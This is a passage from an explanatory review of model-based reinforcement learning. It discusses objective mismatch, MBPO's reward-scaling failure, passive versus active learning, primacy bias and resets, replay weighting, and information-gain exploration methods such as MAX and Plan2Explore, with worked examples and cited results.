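A plateau can also arise because the model is trained to predict the next state, not to help the planner make good decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, then checked whether the models that fitted held-out data better also led to higher reward.

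| Source of the data | Correlation of fit with reward, cart and pole | Correlation of fit with reward, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| PETS's own behaviour | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the better-fitting model always earned proportionally more. None came close.

They then started with a good model of the cart and pole, which gave a reward of 176. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the fit got worse. The reward fell to 98, and the fit improved slightly.

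The altered model resembles a decoy but wasn't shown to be one, because a decoy must predict the results of its *own* policy, and Lambert, Amos and colleagues checked this model against data from the original model's behaviour. If the agent had acted on the altered model and refitted it to the results, the new data might have exposed the error. They explicitly left out such changes in the data, so their experiments show that a model can fit its data well and still produce bad plans without a feedback loop between the two, but not how long this would last in an agent that keeps learning.

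A decoy is an extreme case of objective mismatch, but the remedies differ. More exploration can expose a decoy, while a network that uses its capacity on irrelevant details may need a different training objective. Lambert, Amos and colleagues gave more weight to data near the best trajectory, which helped PETS with small datasets but requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Even data from the right behaviour can be harmful if they are too narrow. PETS did worse when the training data lay too close to the best trajectory, because the model was inaccurate after small departures from it.

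Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the many attempts to align the two goals but said that how best to learn the model remained unresolved.

Old data can be a problem too. *Live in the Moment* (2022) found that even after a model had converged on everything in the replay buffer, its error on newly collected data hardly fell. The proposed cause is that the buffer mixes data from every past policy, so a limited network uses some of its capacity on states the current policy rarely visits. In a settled bad bootstrap, by contrast, the agent's new data would closely match the model's predictions.

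### A fault in the training targets

The clearest case of a collapse that didn't start with the loop involves MBPO, a popular descendant of Dyna. MBPO trains SAC on batches in which 95% of the data is simulated by a learned model. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) confirmed that MBPO learns faster than SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection. They then tried 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a similar collection that runs on the same physics engine. On six of these, MBPO never did better than a random policy, while SAC learned normally.

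MBPO's model was inaccurate even on its own replay buffer. Its typical error was more than 25% of the size of its prediction target on the failed tasks, and it was more than 100% on the tasks with a one-legged hopper. In contrast, the goal-seeking bacteria in the simulation by Tschantz and colleagues predicted the results of their own actions better than any other group.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also replaced the learned model with the simulator. MBPO then made some progress on the tasks where it had failed, but it still didn't reliably beat SAC on four of the six tasks they tested. Model errors, whatever their source, were therefore only part of the problem. Periodically resetting the world model made no difference.

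A year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the failure to its causes in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*. They trained SAC to make a simulated humanoid stand up, then gave the experience from its most consistently successful run to MBPO's model a little at a time, as if MBPO were collecting it. The model still predicted rewards close to zero, even though the data contained many higher ones, so the failure can't have originated with a poor policy collecting poor data.

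The fault came from a difference in scale between the reward and the change in state. MBPO's network predicts both together, and training reduces their combined error. With squared error, for example, being 10% wrong about a speed of 20 adds 4 to the total, while missing a reward of 0.5 completely adds only 0.25. Training therefore improves the speed predictions but does little for the reward predictions. Since most of MBPO's training data is simulated, the near-zero predicted rewards far outnumber the real ones, and the policy gets no useful signal.

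Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled the network's targets so that rewards and states counted equally, and had the network predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one. With both changes, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of the seven tasks where, by their later count, the original MBPO had failed completely. Neither change was enough alone. The two hopper tasks remained unsolved, though removing a contact sensor, whose readings jump abruptly, let the modified MBPO match SAC on one of them.

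Two relatives of MBPO that discard or penalise simulated data when the model is uncertain also failed to make the humanoid stand up until they got the same repair. Measuring uncertainty evidently doesn't help much if the model hasn't learned the reward.

The loop did contribute downstream. The agent underestimated the value of its actions, so it explored less well and collected less varied real data, which slowed learning further. But the repair broke this cycle without any extra exploration. Someone who looked only at the scores and the narrow data could easily have diagnosed a bad bootstrap and chosen the wrong remedy.

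### Learning from another agent's data

The most direct way to separate the learner from its data is to train it on data that another agent collected. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) recorded a model-free agent at five stages of its training, from random movement to near-perfect performance. They trained world models on these fixed recordings and planned with the models. On four of five tasks, the planner's reward was only slightly lower than with the true simulator.

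So a learned model can be good enough for planning if its data are broad and include good behaviour. This fits the idea that the data PETS collected limited its performance, but the comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differed from those in the 2019 benchmark and several were easier.

On the fifth task, the humanoid, every model failed despite about five hours of recorded behaviour. The planner found sequences of actions that the model predicted would make the humanoid float in mid-air. This is model exploitation, and there was no new data to correct it. It also shows that a learned model can be very wrong even without a feedback loop between the model and data collection.

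Other experiments found that *removing* the loop between an agent's actions and its training data hurts performance. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) compared two model-free agents that learned to play Atari games from exactly the same data. Only the active agent chose the actions. The passive agent had the same design but different random starting weights, and it generally played much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents' estimates of the best action differed in more than 75% of states on average.

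Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent and then trained the copy passively, on data from the frozen original. Although the copy started out as skilled as the original, its play collapsed in all but the easiest games. Letting the active agent choose more random actions narrowed the gap between active and passive agents. The gap also shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

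The passive agent can't correct its overestimates, as the delivery robot did at the left-hand door, because it never gets to act on them.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the test on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, a much more recent model-based agent that trains its policy entirely inside its world model. Again, passive agents generally did worse than the active agents whose data they shared, although on some tasks, such as a simplified Space Invaders, the passive agents did as well and learned faster.

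In a small maze, the active agent finished on a path through cells it had visited a median of 650 times. A passive agent trained on the same data took a path through cells that appeared in the data a median of 54.5 times, entered unfamiliar territory and never reached the goal. Some of the deficit came from the policy rather than the model. When Chen and colleagues gave passive agents the active agent's world model throughout training, they still did worse than the active agent, slightly on one hopper task and substantially on a four-legged robot.

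Small amounts of the passive agent's own experience again recovered much of the lost performance, and adding 10% was enough to match the active agent. An adaptive version collected new data only when the model's error on the agent's latest attempts was more than 1.35 times its error on stored data, and needed less than 6% on average.

These comparisons can't show whether the active agent was itself in a bad bootstrap, because both agents learned from its data. If the active agent had missed a better strategy, the data would have contained no examples of it for the passive agent to learn from. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing this in another experiment, where they collected data with an agent that sought only to reduce its model's uncertainty, then trained passive agents on that data. If ordinary DreamerV3 agents often got trapped, the broader data should produce better policies.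 In some tasks the passive agents matched the ordinary active agent, but on two hard tasks they did much worse.

That is weak evidence against frequent traps, because an agent that explores everything spends much of its data on situations irrelevant to the task. On one of the hard tasks, making a four-legged robot run using camera images, agents rewarded for both exploration and success did better than agents rewarded only for success. The best balance between the two rewards varied from task to task.

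### Where model-based agents stand now

Model-based agents no longer generally level off below model-free ones. In late 2024, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil described DreamerV3 as the state of the art for sample-efficient learning on the DeepMind Control Suite, where MBPO's performance had collapsed. With its targets corrected, even MBPO, which dates from 2019, beats SAC on most of the tasks it used to fail.

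No single approach performs best on every benchmark. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite a 2025 comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues in which MR.Q, a model-free agent, was the strongest overall on continuous control. DreamerV3 beat it on Atari games, but with a model forty times larger. These rankings compare finished agents that differ in many ways, so they can't show how much the bad-bootstrap loop reduces any agent's performance.

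Current designs address several of the older faults. TD-MPC, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2022, plans only a short way ahead with its model and uses a learned estimate of the reward beyond that point. This limits the build-up of prediction errors and lets a short plan account for distant rewards, which should help with problems like MountainCar. However, the method doesn't supply data on actions the agent avoids.

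DreamerV3 isn't strictly greedy. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that Dreamer learns a probability distribution over actions and samples from it when acting in the world. It therefore still tries some actions that look slightly worse. This may be enough on tasks where small changes in behaviour lead to small changes in reward, but it would help much less with a change like Sutton's shortcut.

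In 2026, Gammelli and colleagues still described model-based reinforcement learning as limited by the mismatch between prediction and reward, sensitivity to model errors, and the difficulty of learning accurate models in complex environments. *Efficient Adaptation* adds that a model accurate only around the agent's usual behaviour is often tolerable on a single fixed task but becomes a serious weakness when the environment changes. Most of the benchmarks behind these results keep the task fixed, so a high score on them is weak evidence that an agent would notice if a better route opened.

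## Early data, replay and resetting the model

An agent with a wrong model may lack the data to correct it, or may have stored the data but failed to learn from them. In both cases, its scores stop rising. If the data are missing, the agent has to act differently to collect them. If they are already in the replay buffer, changing how the learner trains on them may be enough.

One way to tell the two apart is to give the stuck agent's buffer to a new learner. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues did this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the model-free algorithm SAC on a simulated four-legged robot. They updated the agent's networks nine times per step instead of once, and the agent performed poorly. They then gave its buffer to a newly initialized agent, which they also updated nine times per step. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible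 performance.

The old agent's main problem was therefore in its networks. The test doesn't fully isolate them, because the new agent also collected its own data. But the delivery robot at the two doors would fail the test, because a new learner given the robot's buffer would also estimate that the right door never opens.

### The primacy bias

The *primacy bias* is a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In an extreme demonstration, Nikishin and colleagues let a SAC agent collect 100 data points, updated it on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

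Ordinary replay also favours early data, because the buffer fills gradually, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Suppose the learner stores one record per step and then replays one record at random. By step $T$, it will have replayed the record from step $i$ about

$$\sum_{t=i}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\approx\ln\frac{T}{i}$$

times on average. Over a million steps, that is 9.2 times for the 100th record but only 0.7 times for the 500,000th.

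The order of the data makes no difference to a model that only counts. The delivery robot's estimate for the left door would be the same if its mornings had happened in reverse order. But early training can leave a neural network less able to change. The survey lists three mechanisms: some units output zero and stop learning, the weights grow too large, and the network's internal features collapse into fewer dimensions. Small networks seem more vulnerable. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that early training on one kind of data could impair later learning of another in models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, especially those with little spare capacity.

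A bad bootstrap, by contrast, can trap even an agent whose whole model is a table of eight probabilities. Overfitting and bad bootstraps can still reinforce each other. An agent that has overfitted its early data acts badly, so it collects worse data, and the data it once underweighted may eventually be missing altogether. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for language models, in which pretraining represents rare kinds of example poorly and reinforcement learning then underexplores them.

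Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to replace some or all of the agent's network weights with random ones at regular intervals, while keeping the buffer. With the best settings for each version, resets raised SAC's typical score on the DeepMind Control Suite from 501 to 656, and that of DrQ, which learns from images, from 569 to 762. Agents usually recovered from a reset within a few thousand steps because they could relearn from the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

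In one run on a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, DrQ reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded attempts but learned nothing useful. With resets, it learned to perform almost perfectly. DrQ had already collected the data it needed, so more exploration would have been the wrong fix.

### Resetting the world model

A model-based agent could have a primacy bias in its policy, its world model or both. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, tried to find out which matters more, mostly using MBPO.

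In the first experiment, resetting the agent's policy and value networks on the one-legged Hopper task helped plain SAC but harmed MBPO. The comparison was somewhat uneven because MBPO's networks were reset every 20,000 steps and SAC's every 100,000, which gave MBPO less time to recover.

Qiao and colleagues then varied how often each part trained. MBPO normally updates its world model once every 250 steps. Doubling that rate changed little, but multiplying it by five or ten made performance much worse. The policy could be updated far more often, with performance improving up to 40 updates per step and declining at 80. They attribute the difference to overfitting, since the policy trains on a large and varied supply of simulated data, while the world model trains only on a much smaller set of real data.

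So they reset the world model instead. The modified MBPO repeats these steps:

1. Act in the real environment and store the result in the buffer.
2. Simulate short sequences with the world model, starting from stored states.
3. Update the policy on real and simulated data.
4. At the chosen rate, update the world model on the real data.
5. Every 20,000 steps, randomise the last two of the four hidden layers in each of the model's seven networks.

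The policy and the replay buffer carry over when the model is reset. For DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, the reset covered only the part of the model that predicts the next internal state. Every 200,000 steps, that part's weights were replaced with a mixture of 20% old weights and 80% random ones.

| Task | Default rate, no resets | Default rate, resets | Ten times the rate, no resets | Ten times the rate, resets |
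|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO, HalfCheetah | 10,893 | 10,024 | 11,847 | 11,748 |
| MBPO, Hopper | 3,455 | 3,588 | 2,631 | 3,123 |
| MBPO, Walker2D | 3,812 | 3,612 | 2,398 | 3,266 |
| MBPO, Humanoid | 4,012 | 3,123 | 3,135 | 4,104 |
| DreamerV2, 20 Control Suite tasks | 687 | 633 | 534 | 673 |

Resets helped when the model trained ten times as often as usual, except on HalfCheetah, but they mostly did harm at the default rate. Qiao and colleagues tried MBPO at four training rates. Hopper was the only task where the best score across those rates was higher with resets (3,781) than without them (3,455). For DreamerV2, the best scores were 700 with resets and 687 without. Resets therefore mostly repaired damage that a lower training rate would have avoided. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that resets work only when the primacy bias is strong. This may be why Barkley and Fridovich-Keil saw no benefit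 from resetting MBPO's model on the tasks where it had collapsed.

Another of their measurements is more relevant to bad bootstraps. They trained a separate SAC agent for a million steps and tested MBPO's world models on its experience. Models that had been reset predicted the results of this agent's better behaviour more accurately than models that had not. But the MBPO agents whose models were reset had mostly learned better policies, so they may also have collected more relevant data.

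In principle, a reset could also, by luck, free an agent that lacks the relevant data. A trapped bacterium in the simulation by Tschantz and colleagues had never run in a positive gradient, so its low estimate for running came from its random starting beliefs. If a reset drew a new estimate uniformly between 0 and 1, and replaying the buffer restored the 50% estimate for tumbling, the estimate for running would be higher half the time, and the agent would then run. After five such resets, one in 32 trapped agents would remain trapped, on average. A reset would not help the delivery robot, because its low estimate comes from a stored failure and would return as soon as the robot retrained.

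### What replay can change

Experience replay lets the learner use each real step many times. It also mixes records from different periods, so a few recent steps don't dominate. The more often the learner replays a record, the more weight that record's error has in training. But like any reweighting, replay can't supply a record of an action the agent has never tried.

The weighting of replayed records can still matter a lot. The best-known variant, prioritised experience replay, favours records where the agent's value estimate was most wrong. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) reports that this method raised the median score of an early Atari-playing agent from 48% to 106% of the benchmark's reference level. For world models, researchers have tried giving more weight to records that match the agent's current behaviour and to records the model predicts badly.

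*Live in the Moment* takes the first approach with a method called PDML. It stores every past policy and measures $\xi_i$, the average difference between the action probabilities of policy $i$ and those of the current policy. It weights data from policy $i$ in proportion to $1/\xi_i$, so data from a policy half as different from the current one count twice as much. The current policy's data always get the largest weight.

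| Task | MBPO | MBPO with the best age-based weighting | MBPO with PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2D | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Favouring recent data gave part of the gain, but measuring the similarity between policies gave more. PDML also made the model more accurate on the current policy's experience. This weighting helps when old, irrelevant records use up a network's capacity. It could make a bad bootstrap worse, because the few records of better behaviour may come from an early random phase, and PDML would give them less weight as the policy moved away from that behaviour. *Live in the Moment* warns that the method may do poorly on tasks that need exploration.

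### An object the agent saw but did not learn

The second approach, *Curious Replay*, favours records that the model has rarely trained on or still predicts badly. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, gave record $i$ the priority

$$p_i=c\,\beta^{v_i}+(|\mathcal{L}_i|+\epsilon)^{\alpha},$$

where $v_i$ is the number of times the learner has replayed the record and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the model's error on it at the last replay. They set $c=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.7$, so the first term falls from 10,000 to about 280 after ten replays and 8 after twenty. The constant $\alpha=0.7$ softens the differences between large and small errors, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.

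One test used Plan2Explore, a version of Dreamer that earns reward for reaching situations where its predictions are uncertain. The agent spent 500,000 steps in an empty arena before a magenta ball appeared. The ball was in view for tens of thousands of steps, but the agent's model still couldn't represent it, and the agent took about ten times as long to start hitting the ball as when it had been there from the beginning.

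Old records still far outnumbered new ones 50,000 steps after the ball appeared, when at most one record in 11 could show it. With Curious Replay, the agent was hitting the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times sooner than without it. Its model also learned the ball's appearance much faster.

Curious Replay therefore changed what data the agent collected, even though it only reordered data the agent already had. The stored images contained enough information to make the ball worth approaching. If the ball had been behind a wall, the agent would have had no images of it to replay.

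In another test, Kauvar and colleagues restricted the movement of simulated bodies for 500,000 steps and then removed the restriction. After another 250,000 steps, DreamerV2's average score was 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it. The test resembles Sutton's shortcut maze, except that ordinary movements were enough to reveal the new possibilities.

In 2023, Curious Replay also raised DreamerV3's score on Crafter, a survival game, from 14.5 to 19.4, the highest published score at the time. Ordinary prioritised replay reached 17.0, so about half the gain didn't depend on the new priority formula. On the unchanging Control Suite tasks, Curious Replay made almost no difference to DreamerV3's average and lowered DreamerV2's from 716 to 644.

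*DreamerV3-XP* (2025) added prioritised replay and an exploration bonus to DreamerV3. Prioritised replay consistently reduced the model's prediction error, while the bonus gave modest gains. *PROWL* (2026) favours sequences with high prediction error but also revisits those it hasn't used for a long time. This is useful because a sequence's stored priority can become outdated as the model changes.

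An agent's success can also crowd out useful data. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) reports that as its agent improved, successful games filled the buffer and the world model rarely trained on failures. One remedy was to weight each outcome class by the inverse square root of its frequency. If successes are 100 times as common as failures, this raises the failures' share of the total weight from 1% to 9%. The weighting works only while the buffer still contains failures.

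### Adding data the policy did not choose

Data aggregation can deal with both missing and underweighted data. In Ross and Bagnell's helicopter method, half of each round's data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed exploratory distribution $\nu$, and the learner keeps the data from every round. The method's guarantee depends on $\nu$.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, where lower is better, and let $\bar\pi$ pick one of the learned policies at random for each attempt. For any comparison policy $\pi'$, Ross and Bagnell prove that

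$$J(\bar\pi)\le J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+c\,H\,(\epsilon_{\text{model}}+\epsilon_{\text{regret}}),\qquad c=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi'}(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's average shortfall, and $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error of the best available model on the combined data. $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ is the learner's error beyond that, which shrinks towards zero over many rounds with a suitable learning method. $H$ converts prediction errors into costs and is larger when costs far in the future matter more.

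The crucial assumption is about $c$, which compares how often $\pi'$ takes each action in each state with how often $\nu$ does. The delivery robot's best policy always uses the right door. If the robot uses that door on 10% of mornings under the exploratory distribution $\nu$, $c$ is $1/0.1=10$. If it never uses that door, $c$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. So $\nu$ has to include what a good policy would do, even if it isn't a good policy itself.

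If $\nu$ covers good behaviour and the planner works well, either the learned policies are good or no available model fits the combined data. An engineer can see the second outcome because the training error is high, whereas in a bad bootstrap it can be close to zero.

The even split matters when no model can fit all the data. After 50 equal rounds of Abbeel and Ng's method, the expert data from the first round would still be in the buffer but would make up only 2% of the total, so they would have little influence. The best overall fit might predict them poorly in order to predict the other 98% slightly better. Ross and Bagnell's method keeps the exploratory share at half, but weighting the data towards the current policy would reduce that share.

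In robotics, $\nu$ often comes from human demonstrations or a simple hand-written program. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes demonstrations as quite effective for model-based agents because they show the model what happens in the important states. In one of the team's model-free projects, a hand-written program tried to grasp objects 200,000 times and succeeded only 15–30% of the time. That was enough to start training a policy that eventually succeeded 96% of the time. The team's rule of thumb was to let a learned policy collect data only once it succeeded in at least 20% of its attempts.

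### Actions that always come with the same situation

An agent's habits can also mislead its model about the effects of its actions. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, give the example of a self-driving car that accelerates near the start of a route and brakes near the destination. Because braking goes with later positions in the data, a model might wrongly learn that braking moves the car further along the route. Liang and colleagues call this confounding, but the model receives the car's position as an input, so the underlying problem is close to missing data. Data on accelerating near the destination would correct the error.

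The method makes each prediction in two stages. It first predicts the immediate effect of the action, such as a change in speed, and then how the world changes on its own. If the split is right, the model can learn about acceleration near the start and apply it near the destination. This is like telling the delivery robot that the two doors' chances add up to 150%, because in both cases a correct assumption about structure rules out some wrong models without new data.

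Many different splits could produce the same final predictions, so the method requires a zero action to have no immediate effect. To learn what happens after a zero action, it replaces 10% of the agent's actions with zero. It therefore collects some new data as well as using existing data differently.

Liang and colleagues raised the share of zero actions from 0 to 40% in a toy system where they knew the true intermediate state. The error in the intermediate state fell from 4.04 to 0.011, while the error in the final prediction hardly changed. That was a single training run, but it shows that a model can predict the next state well while being badly wrong about what the action contributed.

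IADD-TR also changes how the agent estimates the value of its actions. It adds a correction divided by the agent's original probability of choosing the action, so rare actions get larger corrections. On five simulated locomotion tasks, with five runs each, the full method matched or outperformed MBPO. Each component usually helped by itself. However, only the versions with the two-stage model collected zero-action data, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the model's structure from the effect of its data.

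The value correction works only if the policy that collected the stored data had some chance of taking every action the current policy might take. The correction divides by the probability of the action under the earlier policy, so a probability of 0.01 multiplies the adjustment by 100, and a probability of zero leaves the correction undefined.

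## Exploring to reduce the model's uncertainty

The simplest way for an agent to collect missing data is *ε-greedy* exploration, which replaces a small share ε of its greedy actions with random ones. If the delivery robot at the two doors uses an ε of 10%, it tries the right door on 5% of mornings. It has recorded one failure there, so two successes would raise its estimate to 67%, above the 60% for the left door. If its next two tries both succeed, this takes about 40 mornings.

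Even after the robot comes to prefer the right door, random exploration still sends it left on 5% of mornings. It loses 0.3 successful exits on average each time, so its regret keeps growing linearly. Reducing ε over time would reduce these losses, but if ε shrinks too early, the robot may not have discovered the better door yet.

### When random steps are hopeless

Random actions work for the robot because one unusual choice is enough to reveal something. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) uses a problem that requires dozens of unusual choices. The agent moves left or right along a chain of 50 states, starting one step from the left end. Staying at the left end earns a reward of 0.001, and staying at the right end earns 1. After 59 steps, the agent returns to the start.

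The right end is 48 steps away, so the agent can take only a few steps in the wrong direction and still get there. An agent that moves entirely at random gets there about once in 50 billion episodes. An ε-greedy agent does even worse if it has already found the small reward and heads for it. With an ε of 10%, it moves right on only 5% of steps, and its chance of reaching the right end in any one episode is less than one in $10^{60}$.

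Shyam and colleagues made the chain harder by swapping the effects of the two actions in about half of the states, so an agent can't succeed by always choosing "right". It has to learn what each action does in each state and use that knowledge to reach states it hasn't seen.

They also quote Watkins, who in 1989 called an agent *meta-stable* if it performs poorly and its policy keeps it from getting the experience it needs to improve. This is very close to a bad bootstrap, though Watkins's definition doesn't require a world model.

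### Measuring what an action could teach

The agents in the bacterial simulation calculated information gain from counts, but a neural network doesn't keep a count for every state and action. A more general definition of information gain uses *entropy*, written $H$, which measures how unpredictable something is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

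Let $\theta$ be the unknown parameters of the world model, $s'$ the next state and $\mathcal{D}$ the data so far. The expected information gain from action $a$ in state $s$ is the *mutual information* between the parameters and the next state:

$$I(\theta;s'\mid s,a,\mathcal{D})=H\big[p(s'\mid s,a,\mathcal{D})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[H\big[p(s'\mid s,a,\theta)\big]\Big].$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the next state after the agent averages the predictions of every model it considers plausible. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which model was true. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, so subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive this form from the expected change in the agent's beliefs about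 $\theta$. This form is useful because the agent can calculate it before acting, without updating its model for every possible result.

An *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same prediction task, can stand in for the set of plausible models. The networks start from different random weights and may train on different samples of the data. They tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little. The information gain is then the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when all the networks make the same prediction.

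Suppose the delivery robot has an ensemble of two networks. Both give the left door a 60% chance of opening. One gives the right door a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%.

| Door | Predictions | Total uncertainty | Average uncertainty within each network | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60% and 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 0 |
| Right | 90% and 10% | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

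The two doors are almost equally unpredictable, but the robot can learn about its model only from the right one.

### Bonuses that chase noise

Some agents instead earn a bonus for the total entropy of their predictions, as MOPE2 did. In the example, this bonus would be only 3% higher for the right door than for the left, and the left door's bonus would never fade, because that door really does stick on 40% of tries. A bonus for raw prediction error has the same flaw. Researchers call this the "noisy TV problem", because an agent rewarded for surprise could keep watching static indefinitely.

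Caron and colleagues showed the difference in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to roll backwards to gain speed. They added noise to the car's movement, either equally everywhere or more strongly at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. As an ensemble learned from random driving, its information gain fell towards zero under both kinds of noise, while its entropy and prediction error levelled off at higher values.

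They then gave the same planning agent either an information-gain bonus or an entropy bonus and ran each version 20 times. With uneven noise, the agent reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 runs using information gain and in only 8 using entropy. Even with equal noise, it succeeded in 17 runs using information gain and 10 using entropy. In principle, equal noise adds the same amount to the entropy bonus everywhere and shouldn't mislead the agent, but the networks' estimates of the noise are inexact. A purely random driver never reached the goal, even in 10,000 steps.

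Caron and colleagues also proved that the information-gain bonus fades to zero as data accumulate, so it eventually stops distorting the task. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs give some probability to models arbitrarily close to the truth. For one family of models, the proof also gives a rate, $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the world's dynamics. At this rate, with $\alpha=1$, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about 4,000 times as much in ten. The bonus may therefore still be large when training ends.

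### Planning towards disagreement

Shyam and colleagues built an agent, MAX, that treats exploration as a planning problem. It starts with a few random actions and then repeats these steps:

1. Train every network in the ensemble on all the data so far.
2. Simulate possible futures from the current state, picking one of the networks at random to predict each step.
3. Score each simulated step by how much the networks disagree about it, ignoring the task's reward.
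4. Find the policy with the highest total score.
5. Follow that policy in the real environment and store the results.

On the 50-state chain, MAX used only three networks and had tried every action in every state after about 15 episodes. Two established exploration methods without a world model had covered about 40% of the state-action pairs after 60 episodes, even though one of them got its bonuses from a lookup table that identified new transitions perfectly.

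In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot had to explore a U-shaped maze. MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps, by which time agents that reacted to past novelty were only about halfway. Despite this coverage, Shyam and colleagues could not get the robot to plan a route to a goal using the learned models, even with larger networks and longer training. They attribute this partly to errors building up over long simulations.

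They also used data collected with HalfCheetah to train policies for two tasks, running and flipping. Data from random exploration were enough for running, but flipping required directed exploration.

MAX has two weaknesses. It calculates the value of each simulated step as though it had learned nothing from the earlier steps, so it sometimes planned to loop between the same two uncertain states on the chain. Noise can also increase the disagreement between its networks. When Shyam and colleagues made the left end of the chain send the agent to one of two states at random, MAX explored more slowly, although it still covered the whole chain. The networks had been trained on only a few random results and learned different predictions from them, so they disagreed most right beside the start.

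### Plan2Explore

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, extended the idea to agents that see only camera images. Their agent, Plan2Explore, uses the world model from the original Dreamer, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list will change. Alongside it, five small networks predict the features of the next image. The agent's reward is the variance of their predictions:

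$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big\|^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction and $K=5$. The variance can stand in for information gain because every network assumes the same fixed amount of noise. The second term of the mutual information is then constant, and only the spread between the networks matters. In a noisy situation, the networks should all learn to predict the average result, so their disagreement still fades.

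Plan2Explore trains an exploration policy entirely inside its world model, runs it in the environment, adds the images it collects to its data and retrains. The researchers give it the task's reward function only after exploration ends. It then uses that function to label the stored data and trains a new policy inside the world model.

Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three runs per task. Without any practice at the task, Plan2Explore nearly matched a Dreamer agent that had received rewards throughout, and it beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop. In a second test, after 1,000 episodes of exploration and then 100 to 150 of practice, it was competitive with Dreamer on every task they tested.

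Sekar and colleagues also trained Dreamer to make the cheetah run forwards, then used its data and model for running backwards and for flipping in either direction. It failed at all three new tasks, doing about as well as an agent with random data, while Plan2Explore did well at all four. Dreamer's narrow experience had left its model of little use for anything but its own task, and the goal-seeking bacteria had the same disadvantage. Dreamer wasn't necessarily in a bad bootstrap, though, because it was good at the task it was trained on.

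Roboticists still use this approach. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a robot that uses a curiosity signal from its world model to collect images that improve its vision.

### Future novelty and past surprise

Many curious agents calculate their bonus only after visiting a state, store it with the experience, and train their policy to earn more of it. This teaches them to return to places that used to be novel. By the time they get back, the model may have nothing left to learn there, and the policy has to unlearn the habit of going there. Shyam and colleagues call this "over-commitment". These agents also have to find something new by accident before they can pursue it.

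An agent that plans with its model can head for a place it has never visited, because its networks already make different predictions about what is there. It can also value information several steps away. If the right door is at the end of a familiar corridor, a plan that covers the whole walk includes the 0.53 bits of information there.

Sekar and colleagues found that Plan2Explore did better than a version that could plan only one step beyond states already in its buffer. Caron and colleagues separated the effect of planning from the effect of the information bonus. In point mazes, where a simple agent has to find a goal, a planner without the bonus did little better than the model-free algorithm SAC. The bonus was also much less effective when added to SAC than when combined with planning. The combination led by a small margin in an open maze and a large one in mazes with walls. In mazes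 with a four-legged robot, only the combination reached the goal.

But planning also depends on the model. If the model wrongly predicts a wall across the corridor, no simulated route reaches the door, so the score leaves out the disagreement behind the door.

### Policies that test their own models

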